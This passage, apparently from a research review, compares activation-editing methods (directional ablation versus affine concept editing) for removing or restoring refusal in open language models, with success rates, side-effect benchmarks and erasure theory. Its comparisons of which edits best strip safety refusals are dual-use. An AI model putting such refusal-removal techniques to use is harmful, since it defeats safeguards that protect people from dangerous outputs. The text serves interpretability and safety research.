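| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 78% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90% | 81% | 76% | 95% |
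| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 53% | 3% | 76% |

These scores come from a stress test in which an extra instruction made the models refuse every validation prompt. Results were similar without the instruction, except that adding the refusal direction made Llama 3.1 70B refuse about 70% of harmless prompts.

ACE removed refusal more often than ablation in the two Gemma models and the smaller Llama, and ablation removed it more often in the other three. Siu and colleagues suggest that some models may represent refusal linearly and others in an affine or nonlinear way. But a linear representation is a special case of an affine one. If a model's harmless mean had no projection on r, ACE at α = 0 and ablation would make the same edit at any given layer, so neither should remove refusal more often. Ablation's advantage in the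 Qwen models more likely comes from acting at every layer, whereas ACE acts at one, or from going past the harmless mean, which seemed to help in Llama 3 8B.

Ablation's complete failure on Gemma 2 27B is poor evidence for ACE, because COSMIC had picked a direction from the model's first layer. The results on Gemma 2 9B are better evidence, because the directions for the two edits came from the same token position and neighbouring layers. There, an ACE edit at a single layer removed much more refusal than ablation applied at every layer. A misplaced zero point would explain this, but the two edits also differ in other ways.

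A harsher version of the stress test also added the refuse-everything instruction to the training prompts. The harmless mean was then an average over prompts that the model refuses, so it was a bad zero point for refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful prompts answered fell from 78% to 11% under ACE but only from 46% to 38% under ablation. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 84% to 43% under ACE and rose from 63% to 84% under ablation. The reference point can't fully explain these results, because the directions changed too and both edits mostly stopped working on Qwen 2.5 72B. Still, ACE needs a reference point as well as a direction, which gives it one more possible source of error than ablation.

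Siu and colleagues also used ACE to restore refusal in five models that rarely refused. At α = 1, the models answered fewer harmful prompts, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. At α = 2 and α = 3, the results were erratic, and Gemma 2 9B answered more harmful prompts than it had before steering. The researchers take this as evidence against both the linear and the affine view, because under either view refusal should rise steadily with α. They acknowledge, however, that r may be a poor estimate of the refusal direction.

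Moving the reference point can't fix this problem, because it shifts every value of α by the same amount, and a curve that rises and then falls keeps that shape. But the experiment is a severe test, since α values of 2 and 3 put activations far beyond the harmful mean, where ordinary prompts may never take them. Also, in a model that answers many harmful prompts, the harmful mean is no longer a clear example of refusal.

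### Side effects

Marshall and colleagues did not measure ACE's other effects on a model. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured these in *SteeringSafety*, which benchmarks five steering methods, including ACE, on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each model to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets covering behaviors such as flattery, moral judgment and reasoning.

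The effectiveness score is the share of the possible improvement in the target behaviour that an edit achieves. The entanglement score is the root mean square of the edit's changes to everything else. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement, so higher is better, and a negative number means the target behaviour got worse.

| Target and edit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
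|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, ablation | no usable direction | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Refusal, ACE | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Hallucination, ablation | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Bias, ablation | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Bias, ACE | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |

For refusal, ACE has the better ratio in the two models that allow a comparison, although it removed fewer refusals on the validation prompts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% of those harmful requests with ablation and 65% with ACE, and the gap on Qwen 2.5 7B was similar. If those scores carry over to the test prompts, ACE's side effects were about a third smaller on Llama and less than half as large on Qwen.

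The ablation cell for Gemma 2 2B is empty because every ablation direction changed the model's next-word predictions on harmless prompts by more than the limit Siu and colleagues set. At least one ACE edit stayed within that limit. This could be because the zero vector lies far from the model's harmless activations, or because ACE edits one layer while ablation edits all of them. The benchmark, like *COSMIC*, changes the method and the number of layers together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

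A method with smaller side effects than others may still have large ones. Averaged over all five methods, steering against refusal changed scores for social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking, by about 13 percentage points, nearly always for the worse. Reasoning scores changed by less than one point.

Marshall and colleagues had left open whether ACE works on other behaviours. For bias, ablation had a better ratio than ACE in every model. For hallucination, ACE clearly beat ablation only on Qwen 2.5 7B, and neither edit worked on Gemma 2 2B. Siu and colleagues suggest that methods based on a difference in means do best when one direction separates the two sets of examples cleanly. This is plausible for refusal but less so for hallucination, and a better zero point would help little if the direction itself were wrong.

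The benchmark used ACE only at α = 0, so it didn't test the method's main claim, that α controls refusal consistently across prompts. Neither study repeated the original comparison of refusal curves or included a recurrent network.

### When ablation is the optimal erasure

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, used the theory of concept erasure to study the zero point. They proved that LEACE, the smallest edit that removes all linear information about a concept, reduces to directional ablation when the activations average to the zero vector and have an identity covariance matrix. An identity covariance matrix means that every direction has a variance of one and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.

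The LEACE formula, v′ = v − M(v − μ), measures from the overall mean μ. With an identity covariance, M picks out only the component along r, which gives

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(μ)

If μ is also zero, the last term disappears and the edit is plain ablation.

With the last term included, the edit has the same form as ACE but uses the overall mean instead of the harmless mean. If a share p of the prompts is harmful, then μ = r⁻ + pr, and the edit is ACE at α = p. So erasure theory also uses a reference point, but one that lies between the two class means. Real activations generally meet neither condition, so ablation changes them more than erasure requires.

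Gaintseva and colleagues also derived edits that replace one concept with another. The usual method reflects an activation by subtracting its projection twice, but this also turns the second concept into the first. When they used it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, prompts for motorcycles began to produce horses. The score for how well those images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9. With MidSteer, which changes only the source concept, the score stayed at 70.7.

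The MidSteer formula also leaves the overall mean unchanged, so it too measures from an average activation instead of the zero vector. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B. At the highest strength in their main results, the ordinary edit cut a score for preserving unrelated content from 8.46 to 3.11, while a LEACE-based reflection and MidSteer kept it at about 8.5. Both of these edits correct for the mean and the covariance together, so the result doesn't isolate the mean's contribution. They don't discuss ACE in their review of earlier work, and their main experiments don't cover refusal.

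### More than one direction

Researchers sometimes confuse how many dimensions refusal occupies with where its zero point lies. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues cite Marshall and colleagues among those who suggest that refusal occupies several dimensions, but Marshall and colleagues' method, ACE, assumes one dimension and changes only the location of its zero point.

Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that multiple independent directions can control refusal and that these directions form multidimensional cones. A cone contains every vector made by adding non-negative multiples of a few basic directions. If refusal has this structure, r is one direction within a larger region.

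A reference point would not solve that problem. ACE sets an activation's level along r and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged, including any others that control refusal. One could extend ACE to all the directions in the cone at once by replacing the activation's projection onto them with the harmless mean's projection. That edit would need a reference point for the same reason ACE does, but it would also need the other directions, which a single difference in means can't provide.

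Another problem is that r may mix two concepts. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which would settle a question that Arditi and colleagues had left open. Changing the zero point doesn't separate the two concepts, because r still points in the same direction. Using different prompts might separate them. For example, comparing harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses with ones it answers would vary refusal while holding harmfulness roughly constant.

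In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at refusals that have little to do with harm. A model may decline because a request is incomplete, because it lacks the ability, or because the question assumes it has a body. They assembled 11 categories of refusal, including several kinds of safety refusal, and computed a difference in means for each in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and the first Qwen 7B chat model.

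The directions clearly differed between categories. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% on the benign ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction from questions that treat the model as human produced refusals about not being human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

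The researchers describe this as a single control knob with different styles of refusal. The main scores are weak evidence for it, because almost any strong push towards refusal would produce the same result once a model refuses nearly everything. They have better evidence from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. A core set of features recurred across the 11 categories, while others were specific to one style or subject.

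Removing refusal was less uniform. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction from one category and tested the effect on refusals of all kinds, the ablation usually stopped few of them. Ablating the main safety direction stopped 14% of refusals in Llama and 2% in Gemma. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma.

The choice of direction must account for much of the difference in results in Gemma 2 9B, because ablating the mixed direction worked well in that model with the same zero vector. A misplaced zero may also contribute, which is worth testing because ACE did much better than ablation in this model in *COSMIC*. It would not explain the results for adding directions, because addition doesn't use a reference point.

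### How widely researchers use ACE

Siu and colleagues adopted ACE most clearly, making it a standard method in both of their studies. *Centered Ablation* also describes ACE as a way of measuring from the harmless mean. Plain ablation remains common elsewhere. Joad and colleagues used it throughout, as did Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, published two years after the correction.

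Some of this is reasonable, because ablation doesn't require estimating a reference point and often removes more refusals. Steering in general is also in doubt as a practical tool, since prompting a model worked better than every steering method tested on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. *COSMIC*, *SteeringSafety* and the main experiments of *MidSteer* later compared edits with one another and not with prompts, so they don't overturn that result. The AxBench result matters less to researchers who edit activations to learn what a direction does, because a prompt changes many things in a model at once.

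For that kind of research, the zero point can matter even when nobody edits the activations. Epifantsev and colleagues asked why models answer hazardous multiple-choice questions that they refuse in open-ended form. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's activation and the refusal direction. It averaged 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model mostly refused, and about 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. They describe this as roughly a threefold suppression.

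That ratio is measured from zero, but harmless prompts in the same experiment scored about 0.03. Measured from that level, the open-ended questions score more than ten times as high as the multiple-choice ones. A ratio that changes so much with the zero point means little. Placing the scores between those of harmless and harmful prompts, as ACE does with projections, is more informative. Clearly harmful prompts scored about 0.34, so the open-ended questions lie a little over a quarter of the way from harmless to harmful, and the multiple-choice versions about 2% of the way. This strengthens Epifantsev and colleagues' conclusion that the multiple-choice format keeps the refusal signal near its harmless level.
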